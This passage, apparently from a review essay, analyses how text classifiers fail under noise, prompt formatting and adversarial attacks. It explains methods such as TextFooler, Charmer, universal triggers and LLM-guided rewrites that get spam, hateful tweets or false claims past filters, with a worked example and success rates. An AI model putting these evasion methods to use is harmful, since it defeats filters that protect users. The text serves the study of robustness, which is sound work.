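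Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, measured how a classifier's accuracy changes as noise gets heavier. They asked GPT-5-mini to label the sentiment of texts from four datasets and gave it 20 labelled examples in the prompt. A severity setting from 0 to 1 controlled the chance of corrupting each word. A corrupted word could gain or lose letters, have two neighbouring letters swapped, contain a keyboard typo, or vanish completely. The researchers repeated the test five times at each severity and fitted a straight line to the results:

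$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{severity}$$

| Dataset | Slope $\beta_1$ |
|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | −0.42 |
| Yelp (reviews with one to five stars) | −0.41 |
| Financial PhraseBank (financial news) | −0.37 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | −0.21 |

A slope of −0.42 means fitted accuracy falls by 42 points between clean text and the heaviest noise. All four declines were statistically significant ($p < 10^{-10}$).

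Text length seems to explain the differences in accuracy loss better than the number of classes does. A full review usually contains several clues to the writer's opinion, while a single sentence, as in SST-2, may contain only one. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that accuracy fell less on IMDB than on Yelp because IMDB has two classes, so a model that guesses is still right half the time, compared with a fifth of the time on Yelp. But SST-2 also has two classes, and accuracy fell the most there.

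These slopes overstate the model's errors, because the noise sometimes changes the correct answer. If the noise deletes "not" from "not good", a model that answers "positive" has classified the remaining text correctly. A straight line also can't show whether accuracy fell steadily or held up until the noise became severe, which matters to a user who makes occasional typos.

The researchers treat a decline in accuracy as a good sign, because a model that stays accurate after noise has destroyed the evidence must be relying on something else, such as memorised data. When they added noise to tables of numbers instead of text, accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks. Steady accuracy under noise can therefore mean either that a model is robust or that it was not using the input.

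In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tried character substitutions, extra spaces and a harmless closing phrase on a small spam filter. None of the spam messages they display got through as a result, but they show only a few and give no totals, so we can't estimate a success rate.

### Changing only the format

Formatting experiments usually change the template around the text, not the text itself. In a spam filter, for example, the operator chooses the template and the spammer normally can't change it. A large formatting effect therefore means that the classifier's accuracy depends heavily on an arbitrary choice by its operator, not that an outsider could easily fool it. A template that produces small margins might also make an outsider's attack easier, but the studies below didn't test this.

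Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent templates. Each template consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar varies the separators, the spacing between fields, the capitalisation of the descriptors and, in lists, the numbering and brackets. The wording and order of the descriptors stay the same, so "Passage: … Answer: …" could become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …" but not "Text: … Label: …". The solved examples in the prompt also follow the new format.

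"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" (Sclar et al., 2023) tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random prompt formats for each, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate this sensitivity to formatting.

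Some of the changes were tiny. In a task with four categories of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so with the colons the model was probably favouring particular wrong labels. In another task, writing "comment" and "answer" in lower case instead of capitals raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

It was also hard to predict which formats would work. The researchers made two small changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, the same rate as for three accuracies in random order. An operator therefore can't count on finding a good format by improving a bad one step by step. A format that suited one model also often failed to suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, switching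 to another format reversed their order, also by at least two points, about 14% of the time.

A prompt's format can be identified from the model's last vector, which the model uses to compute its label. Sclar and colleagues reduced LLaMA-2-7B's last vectors to 100 numbers each and trained a simple classifier to identify which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they analysed.

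The models in that study are now old, and tests on newer ones give mixed results. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found that scores differed by 18 to 46 points. Larger models were not much more stable. On a common-sense test, scores varied by 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29.1 points for the 8B version. In a separate lookup task, better-performing separators were associated with more attention to the relevant parts of the examples, which fits the idea that formatting can redirect attention.

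Some newer models vary much less. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) includes a side test of five ways to mark off segments of a prompt. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested seven models on image questions, varying the separators, labels and brackets around the answer options. Gemma-3's accuracy varied by only 1.5 points when just the labels and brackets changed, although the paper argues that such choices make benchmarks unreliable.

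| Study | Model | What changed | Spread in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | LLaMA-2-70B | 320 templates | 17.1 points (median task) |
| Su and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 30 separators | 18.3 points |
| Su and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 30 separators | 29.4 points |
| Su and colleagues | GPT-4o | 30 separators | 45.6 points |
| *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* | Gemma-3 | 16 styles of option label | 1.5 points |
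| *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* | Gemma-4-31B | 5 segment formats | 2.6 points |
| *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* | Qwen-3.6-27B | 5 segment formats | 3.7 points |

These tests differ too much to show whether newer models have largely solved the problem. Trying five formats will usually produce a smaller spread than trying 320. The figures for Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.6 are also averages over 15 tasks, so a gain on one task can offset a loss on another. To measure progress, someone would have to run Sclar and colleagues' procedure on current models.

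*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 164 programming problems, adding only spaces, tabs or line breaks to the end of each prompt. The share of problems solved on the first attempt ranged from 0% to 34%, depending on what was added. Many tokenizers attach a space to the start of the following word, so a prompt that ends in a space can force the model to continue with a token it rarely sees in that position. The same could happen to a classifier that compares label words, because its prompt stops where the label should begin. But the effect may not be as large, because a program takes many tokens and a label may take only one.

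### How much of the spread comes from scoring

A model can also lose marks for a correct answer if the scoring program doesn't recognise it. Exact matching compares the model's text with the expected answer, so "The answer is B" might count as wrong when the program expects "B". Log-likelihood scoring instead compares the probabilities of the options, just as some classifiers compare the probabilities of label words.

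When Sclar and colleagues scored answers by exact matching, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% when they ranked the options by probability. Failure to answer in the expected form may therefore explain about half of these large effects, but it can't explain the rest, because ranking always yields a valid option.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring causes most of the apparent sensitivity. They gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt, varying both wording and format, and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when a language model judged the written answers.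 The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

Scoring answers with careful rules worked about as well as scoring them with a language model. On maths problems, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable rankings. So at least some of the large spreads in earlier work probably came from crude scoring.

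However, individual answers can change even when overall accuracy is stable. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 prompts. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge the figure was 86%, so the verdict changed at least once on about one question in seven. Overall accuracy barely moved because some answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right, but that balance doesn't help someone whose email is newly misfiled.

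Some classifiers use log-likelihood scoring in deployment. If a spam filter compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", a format that distorts those probabilities changes which emails reach the inbox, even if the model might have given the right answer when writing freely. Log-likelihood scoring may therefore be a fair test of such a classifier even if it is an unfair test of what the model knows.

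Two studies suggest that prompt format affects measured accuracy both through scoring and through real changes in performance. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that some models copied the placeholder from the answer template instead of replacing it with an answer. No scoring rule could mark such a response correct, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could solve the problem. In *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), some templates improved accuracy even when the scoring program could already read nearly all the answers. The researchers also padded the prompts to similar lengths. Average sensitivity on their index was 0.391 for all prompts and 0.394 for those that differed in length by at most 5%, so length does not seem to explain the sensitivity.

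### Average damage and the worst case

A test with randomly chosen changes can easily miss the most harmful one. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% on MMLU across Su and colleagues' 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. It scored only 33.0% with the worst separator, a question mark, which is more than four standard deviations below the average. Someone who tried five of the 30 at random would have had a five in six chance of missing the question mark.

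The spread between the best and worst results tends to grow with the number of formats tested. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. The true worst case may therefore be worse than any result found so far. A tester can try all of 30 separators or 320 templates, but not every possible misspelling of an email.

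Average accuracy loss can also be misleading when there is no attacker. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, on ordinary typos and mixed noise, which lowered its accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. The researchers found that a loss of a few points can be enough to break a guarantee based on a confidence threshold. Suppose an operator acts automatically only on decisions above a threshold, chosen on clean text so that 95% of the accepted decisions would be right. If typos make two more of every 100 accepted decisions wrong, accuracy falls to 93% and the guarantee fails.

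They also tested a second model, Laya, after fine-tuning it for the task. Laya was 1.2 points more accurate than Jev on clean English text but 2.7 points less accurate under the heaviest English noise, so noise lowered its accuracy by about 3.9 points more. By these averages, Laya is somewhat more sensitive to typos than Jev. The researchers then ran a greedy search for harmful typos on 200 texts per language and found that a few well-chosen typos could flip decisions that Laya had made with high confidence. Random edits seldom overcome the large margin behind such decisions, so a test with random typos would probably have made them look safe.

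## Experiments with attacks found by search

The greedy typo search that flipped Laya's confident decisions is one of many ways to look for a harmful edit. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trace the idea of searching for such edits to a 2005 study by Lowd and Meek, who got spam past statistical filters by adding a few well-chosen words. Later methods differ mainly in what they edit and in how much access to the model the attacker needs.

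### How the searches work

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the gradient-based estimate $g \cdot (e_t - e_a)$ to rank possible swaps and makes the one with the largest predicted effect. Computing the gradient requires the full model. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out, using it to choose single characters also requires a model that reads text character by character. A model that reads words or parts of words has no separate vector for each letter.

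*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that needs only the probabilities a classifier returns. It ranks the words in a text by importance, then replaces them with near-synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes.

To measure a word's importance, TextFooler deletes the word and records how far the probability of the original label falls. If the deletion changes the label, it adds the rise in the new label's probability, which pushes such words up the ranking. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives "The plot drags but the cast is superb." a probability of 0.82 for "positive". With invented scores, the ranking might look like this:

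| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| but | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| cast | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| plot | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| drags | 0.93 | −0.11 |

Removing "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.51 and raises that of "negative" by 0.51, so the word's score is 1.02. The score for "drags" is negative because removing it raises the probability of "positive". TextFooler skips common function words such as "but", "the" and "is" because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

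It then looks for a substitute for "superb" among up to 50 words with the most similar vectors, keeping only those that have a similarity of at least 0.7 and are the same part of speech. A separate model measures how similar the whole sentence is before and after each swap, and the attack discards candidates that score below a threshold of, say, 0.80.

| Substitute for "superb" | Sentence similarity | Probability of "positive" |
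|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| magnificent | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| grand | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| lavish | 0.74 | rejected |

None of the three remaining words changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "grand", which lowers the probability the most, and moves on to "cast". Suppose "troupe" now lowers the probability to 0.47 with a similarity of 0.87, and "company" lowers it to 0.44 with a similarity of 0.84. Both change the label to "negative". TextFooler picks "troupe" because that sentence is more similar to the original, and the attack ends with "The plot drags but the troupe is grand."

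DeepWordBug, from Gao and colleagues in 2018, also starts by finding important words, but adds a random typo to each instead of replacing it with a synonym. Charmer, the character attack from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, ranks positions instead of words. A text of 100 characters has 201 positions, because an attacker can also insert a character in the 101 gaps before, between and after the existing ones. Charmer puts a space at each position in turn (or deletes the space already there) and measures how much the loss changes. It then tries every character at only the positions where the loss changed most.

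This shortcut greatly reduces the number of model runs. With an alphabet of 60 characters plus deletion, trying every option at all 201 positions takes 201 × 61 = 12,261 runs. Testing each position with a space and then trying every option at only the best 20 takes 201 + 20 × 61 = 1,421. Charmer ranks the positions again after each edit, while TextFooler ranks the words only once and can miss a word that becomes important after an earlier swap.

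The search for a universal trigger measures the loss over many texts, because the same words must work on all of them. Wallace and colleagues did this in 2019 with a gradient-guided search over word vectors. Their triggers are easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* gives an example whose words appear 14 times on average in a set of film reviews, compared with 6,700 times for the words of ordinary reviews. The paper replaces the search over words with a search over the input to a text generator. The attacker starts from a random vector, lets the generator turn it into a phrase, and adjusts the vector to raise the classifier's loss. A limit on how far the vector can move helps keep the phrase fluent. The attacker repeats this from 256 starting points and picks a phrase that is natural and harmful to the classifier.

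### Results on BERT and its contemporaries

TextFooler's best-known target was BERT, a text encoder from 2018 with 110 million parameters. Jin and colleagues trained one copy for each of five tasks and attacked 1,000 texts per task.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
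| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Full film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

These figures imply attack success rates between 80% and 93%, but the averages can hide differences between attack directions. In the fake news task, making a fake article look real, as someone spreading false stories would need to, was much harder than making a real article look fake, which was easy.

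The attack's success depended heavily on which words it replaced. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly selected words, using the same replacement procedure and changing the same share of words, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3% on film review sentences, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On news topics it was 80.8%, compared with 12.5%.

Charmer needed far smaller edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared it with the older attacks on a BERT model that sorts news by topic:

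| Attack | Attack success rate | Average character edits | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | 79.0% | 53.2 | 3.8 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 8.7 |

TextFooler's 79.0% success rate is lower than the 87% implied by Jin and colleagues' figures for the same kind of news, so the rate depends on the model and settings. Charmer also succeeded more than 95% of the time against Llama 2 and Vicuna, two much larger language models. So an attacker who can see a model's scores may need to change only a few characters of the input, even to fool a general language model.

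Universal triggers also worked well on the models of that period. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* tested eight-word triggers on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. On negative film reviews, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 2.9% with Wallace and colleagues' method and to 8.6% with a method that produces more fluent triggers. Human raters judged 44% of texts with a fluent trigger to be natural, compared with 23% for Wallace and colleagues' triggers and 83% for unaltered text.

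The trigger paper's most dramatic figure is less convincing. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a trigger cut accuracy on true entailments from 89.8% to zero. The researchers put the trigger in front of the second sentence. If it adds a claim that the first sentence doesn't support, the combined text no longer follows, and the model is right to change its answer. Contradictory pairs are a fairer test, because an extra claim can't remove a contradiction. Accuracy on those still fell from 79.8% to 26.8%.

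### Whether the altered text keeps its label

The same doubt applies to synonym attacks. "The plot drags but the troupe is grand" probably still deserves the label "positive", but the praise is weaker, and a reader could take "grand" to mean large or showy.

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers per task check 100 altered film review sentences and 100 altered SNLI examples. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI examples. The altered texts also scored nearly as well as the originals for grammar, with the film reviews scoring 4.01 out of 5 after alteration and 4.22 before. Small changes in meaning are more likely to change the correct label in SNLI. For example, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat running, but "a girl is running" does not.

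Later checks were less favourable. Participants in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* kept the original label for only about 72% of attacked texts. That figure combines nine attacks, so it doesn't directly contradict the 92% for TextFooler, but it comes from a much larger test of whether word swaps preserve the label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Hou and colleagues, who reported that 56.5% of their own word-based attacks changed the meaning.

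Automatic checks are a poor substitute for human readers in judging whether an attack preserves meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Morris and colleagues that suggests limiting the number of edited characters in character attacks and requiring similar vectors in word attacks. Similar vectors don't guarantee similar meanings, however. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses for its sentence check. A sentence calling a project a complete success and one calling it a complete failure received a similarity score of 0.82. A spam message and a rewrite that still urged the reader to call the same phone number scored only 0.29.

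A search makes this problem worse because it looks for any edit that lowers the original label's score. An edit that really makes a review less positive will usually lower that score, so invalid edits are more likely to end up among the successes than among the failures.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews correctly, and an attack alters all of them and changes the classifier's label for 40. Readers then check every altered review and decide that the original label no longer fits 35 of them. These 35 include 25 of the 40 reviews whose labels changed, so only 15 of the changed labels are errors.

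| How the researcher counts | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore whether the label still holds | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Drop invalid texts from the flipped ones only | 15 of 75 | 20% |
| Drop all invalid texts | 15 of 65 | 23% |
| Count invalid texts as failed attacks | 15 of 100 | 15% |

The raw figure is nearly twice any of the others. Dropping all invalid texts gives the best estimate of how often a valid edit fools the classifier. Counting them as failures probably understates the attack's success rate if the search stopped at the first flip, because an attacker who noticed that an edit had ruined the message could have kept looking for a better one.

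### Tests on newer classifiers

Sultana and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as zero-shot classifiers, with an instruction but no labelled examples. The models had to detect spam, hateful tweets, toxic comments and false political claims. The researchers attacked only harmful texts that the model had classified correctly, trying to make it classify them as harmless.

The first experiment used an existing attack in which a language model adds typos, swaps in synonyms or paraphrases the text without information about the classifier's response. Across two models and five datasets, the success rate was zero in seven of the ten combinations and about 1% in the other three. Zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would still mean the models were very robust to this kind of edit. The result does not show that they would withstand TextFooler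 or Charmer, which use the classifier's scores to choose their edits.

The researchers then used feedback from the classifier, which gave the attacker only labels. The first of four prompts has a language model explain why the text got its label, the second turns the explanation into instructions, the third rewrites the text, and the fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the rewrite fails, the process repeats for up to eight rounds.

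| Texts | Success against Llama-3-70B | Success against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 51.5% |
| Other spam | 61.3% | 47.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| False political claims | 100% | 65.5% |

The highest success rates are the least trustworthy, because the rewrites may change what the text says. In one published example, a model instructed to remove any hateful or offensive language from a tweet replaced a slur with "person", so a classifier that no longer flags the tweet has made no mistake. In another, a false claim that a politician was responsible for a loan guarantee became a claim that he supported it, which could be true. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites often seemed less aggressive than the originals, and they relied on a language model to score similarity.

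The spam results are more believable, because a message can be completely reworded and still be spam. However, some of the rewrites replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. The researchers argue that a spammer could put the details back, but they don't report testing whether the filter would then catch the message. A simpler version of the attack, which skips the explanation and the tailored instructions, did better against Llama-3-70B on both spam datasets, but many of its rewrites kept only fragments of the original. Around half of the spam messages got past GPT-4o, but given these problems, that figure is best read as an upper estimate for this method.

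Tang and Li asked where in an email an attacker should put extra words. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT as spam filters on two email collections. They chose the words by attacking a simpler filter and keeping those that helped flip its decisions and appeared only in legitimate mail. They then inserted these words into spam at different positions, either as a list or as a sentence.

| Position of the inserted text | Spam that got through |
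|---|---|
| None inserted | 0% to 11% |
| At the start | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 27% to 53% |
| After the second sentence | 10% to 38% |
| After the third sentence | 4% to 21% |
| At the end | 1% to 12% |

The 100% probably reflects the experiment's design rather than a total failure of the filters. The filters read at most 32 tokens of each email. A list of 11 to 23 unusual words, many of them rare names that a tokenizer splits into several tokens, takes up most or all of that space, and the full sentences are longer still. When an email starts with such text, the filter sees little or none of the spam, which would make detection hard for any filter.

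Tang and Li offer another explanation, that language models use the early part of an email to interpret the rest. This fits BERT poorly, because BERT processes text in both directions yet showed the same pattern as GPT-2. The 32-token limit explains the results for both models. Text inserted after the first sentence still pushes some of the spam past the limit, and text added at the end of a long email falls outside it and has no effect. A better test would give the filters whole emails and compare the chosen words with neutral filler of the same length. Until someone runs that test, the study is better evidence about filters that cut off their input than about the effect of the chosen words.

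Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, attacked five BERT-type models that classify the sentiment of Arabic tweets. The most striking result comes from diacritics, small marks that show how to pronounce a word.

| Model | Before the attack | With added diacritics | With look-alike letters | With changed conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
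| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 36% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 73.5% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 55% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97.5% |

The differences are surprisingly large, given that all five models are built on similar principles. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT was more robust because it had learned from a wide range of dialects and from tweets that mix scripts. The tweets used to fine-tune all five models contained no diacritics, which may explain part of the damage. Stripping the marks before classification would probably undo it. However, diacritics can change an Arabic word's meaning, and the researchers checked meaning only with similarity scores.

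Their paraphrase attack is harder to interpret. A summarisation model rewrote the tweets, and all five models classified the same rewrites. The models' accuracy fell to between 11% and 28%. If the rewrites had only removed the sentiment, a model guessing between two equally common labels would still be right about half the time. Accuracy far below that on a shared set of texts suggests that many rewrites expressed the opposite sentiment, or that the researchers kept mainly the ones that fooled a model. Without human readers to check the rewrites, we can't tell how many of these results are real errors.

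### Small edits and flawed arguments

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a search with a validity check to test Jev on 862 questions about short texts, such as which kind of answer a customer needs. For most attacks, a language model proposed edits, and the next round built on the ones that Jev's probabilities showed were working. The researchers attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly. They also sent each of these again unchanged to measure how often Jev erred by chance, which was in 0.17% of calls.

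Other language models then reviewed each altered text to decide whether the original answer still held. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that were wrong when Jev's confidence was at least 0.8. This is the error rate for an operator who acts automatically only on those answers.

| Change to the request | Success before review | Success after review | Median queries per success | Wrong among confident answers |
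|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 41.2% | 24.1% | 578 | 10.0% |
| Synonyms | 27.5% | 9.1% | 109 | 0.9% |
| Paraphrased sentence | 10.4% | 8.0% | 18 | 0.5% |
| New order of options | 2.4% | 2.4% | 24 | 0.0% |
| Someone's opinion of the answer | 63.5% | 57.5% | 24 | 41.0% |
| Irrelevant background | 75.9% | 67.4% | 24 | 56.3% |
| Flawed argument | 79.6% | 77.2% | 24 | 81.6% |

Synonyms and paraphrases had little effect. Even before the review, synonyms succeeded on only 27.5% of questions, compared with 80% to 93% for TextFooler on BERT, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and the limits on edits were different. In addition, 586 of the 862 reference labels came from Jev's own repeated answers. Few of these labels are likely to be wrong, since three language models agreed with nearly all of them. But a question that Jev answers the same way ten times in a row probably has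 a large margin, so Jev might be easier to flip on an independently labelled set.

Character edits flipped almost a quarter of the decisions, so Hu and colleagues' description of small edits as barely affecting the model is fair only for synonyms and paraphrases. These attacks needed many queries, but 578 queries cost only about three cents at the five cents per thousand that Chen and colleagues paid. A confidence threshold would still catch many of the flips, since only 10% of the confident answers under this attack were wrong.

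Flawed arguments were far more effective. In one example, a customer asks how many disposable payment cards they can create per day, and Jev has to say what a complete answer must contain. The correct choice is "limit". Jev still chose it with a confidence of 1.00 after character edits, synonym swaps, a paraphrase and a reordering of the options. The researchers then added an argument that the number of cards depends on how much money is in the account, and Jev switched to "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96. An operator with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have acted on that answer.

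These arguments worked without giving Jev any instructions. When Hu and colleagues excluded the 17 arguments that contained command-like phrases, the rest succeeded 77.6% of the time, slightly more often than the full set. Direct prompt injection succeeded 92% of the time, so hidden commands could have explained the arguments' success if the rate had fallen after the exclusion.

On a sample of 465 question-attack pairs, the full search flipped 43.2% of decisions, compared with 13.1% for the first proposal alone. For character edits, synonyms and paraphrases combined, the first proposal flipped only 0.8%.

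The validity review lowered the success rate across all twelve attacks in the benchmark, including prompt injection, from 55.1% to 46.3%. Counting the removed texts as failures lowers it further, to 32.3%. The strictest part of the review covered only texts that had fooled at least one model, which tends to make the 46.3% too low, as in the second row of the invented count above. The reviewers were also unreliable. On a sample of about 50 texts, the first review and the stricter one each agreed with another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, only about three quarters of the time. Of the seven attacks in the table, synonyms are the most sensitive to such errors, because the review removed two thirds of their apparent success. The figure for flawed arguments hardly changed.

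No human readers judged the arguments, so we don't know how many people would also have been persuaded. An operator can correct typos before classification, but can't delete every argument from a customer's message, because the customer's explanation is often the evidence the classifier is supposed to use.

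## How often attacks transfer between models

Character edits against Jev took hundreds of queries per successful attack. An attacker who can't send that many, or doesn't want the provider to notice them, can build the attack on a source model and transfer it to the target. Published success rates for transferred attacks range from below 1% to 99%, partly because models differ and partly because researchers counted different texts and used different baselines.

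### Transfer among 63 small classifiers

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic measurement of how often attacks transfer between text classifiers. They trained 63 classifiers to sort news by topic and another 63 to sort sentences from film reviews by sentiment. In each set, 60 were LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs (which process the text in both directions) or convolutional networks (CNNs, which process short runs of neighbouring words or letters). These differed in depth, in whether their input was words, characters or both, and in their initial word vectors. The other three were BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

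The researchers attacked 1,000 test texts per task with two methods that swap words for synonyms. PWWS is greedy, like TextFooler. The other method, a genetic algorithm, keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the best ones. They drew 500 attacks at random from those that fooled a source model and ran them through every other model. The table gives the average share that fooled the target, for PWWS on news topics.

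| Attack built on | LSTM target | Two-way LSTM target | CNN target | BERT-type target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Two-way LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT-type | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Fewer than half of the attacks transferred, even between models of the same type. Attacks built on BERT-type models fooled LSTMs 36% of the time, compared with 19% in the other direction.

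These figures count every attacked text that the target model misclassified, even if it had also misclassified the original. The BERT model that Jin and colleagues trained on the same news collection misclassified about 6% of texts without any attack, so a few of the 19 percentage points may be ordinary errors.

The way a model cuts up text mattered more than its type. Attacks built on models that read whole words fooled other word-reading models 46% of the time but character-reading models only 21% of the time. In the other direction, attacks built on character-reading models fooled each other 39% of the time and word-reading models 26% of the time. (The word-reading models here started from random word vectors.)

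### Correcting for fragile targets

Some classifiers are easy to fool with almost any attack, so a high transfer rate may be due more to the target's weakness than to its similarity to the source. To correct for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each target twice, with the same settings but different random starting weights. They attacked one copy and tested the resulting inputs on the other. They used the transfer rate between the two copies as that target's baseline and compared it with the rates from other source models.

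In their example, attacks built on a source model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time. Suppose that attacks built on a copy of A fool A 90% of the time, and attacks built on a copy of B fool B 60% of the time. C's attacks fall 20 points short of this base rate on A and 10 points short on B, so by this measure C has more in common with B. An attacker using C would still rather target A, because more of the attacks work there.

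To find which design choices matter most, the researchers changed one at a time and averaged the shortfalls, given here in percentage points:

| What differs between source and target | News, PWWS | News, genetic | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture (LSTM, CNN and so on) | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Starting word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
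| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack. Under the genetic algorithm, even a change of tokenization lowers the transfer rate by at most 5 points. The subtracted figures alone don't show whether a small shortfall means that attacks transfer to different models almost as well as to a copy, or that they hardly transfer even to the copy. For a target with a base rate of 4%, for example, the shortfall can't exceed 4 points.

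The tokenization row also mixes two changes. The models that used both words and characters as input started from ELMo, a set of vectors already trained on a large body of text, so they differed in prior training as well as tokenization. The gap between 46% and 21% for word-only and character-only models doesn't involve this difference in training, so tokenization probably matters a lot under PWWS.

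We can roughly apply the correction to LSTMs and BERT by using the transfer rate within each type to approximate the base rate. Attacks built on LSTMs then fall 20.6 points short of the base rate on BERT-type models (39.6 − 19.0), and attacks built on BERT-type models fall 9.1 points short on LSTMs (44.8 − 35.7). This reduces the difference between the two directions from 16.7 points to 11.5. The true base rates are probably higher, because two copies of one design should be more alike than BERT and RoBERTa are.

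### Whether a stronger source model helps

The lopsided rates might suggest that an attacker should build attacks on the strongest model available, as Jin and colleagues concluded from their tests of TextFooler. They collected altered texts that had fooled one model and measured how accurately two others classified them. They wrote that attacks built on BERT, their most accurate model, transferred better.

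Their published figures mostly support the opposite conclusion. A fair comparison keeps the target model the same and changes only the source model, which is possible for four targets. Lower accuracy means more attacks transferred.

| Task | Target | Accuracy on attacks built on BERT | Accuracy on attacks built on the other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | CNN | 84.1% | 74.9% (LSTM) |
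| Full film reviews | LSTM | 85.1% | 84.9% (CNN) |
| SNLI | InferSent | 58.2% | 49.4% (ESIM) |
| SNLI | ESIM | 54.6% | 62.7% (InferSent) |

InferSent and ESIM are older models built for tasks like SNLI. BERT was the better source of attacks in only one of the four comparisons, and in two of the others it was worse by about 9 points. Averaging over each source's targets can hide this, because BERT's average leaves out BERT itself, which was the hardest target for attacks from the other models.

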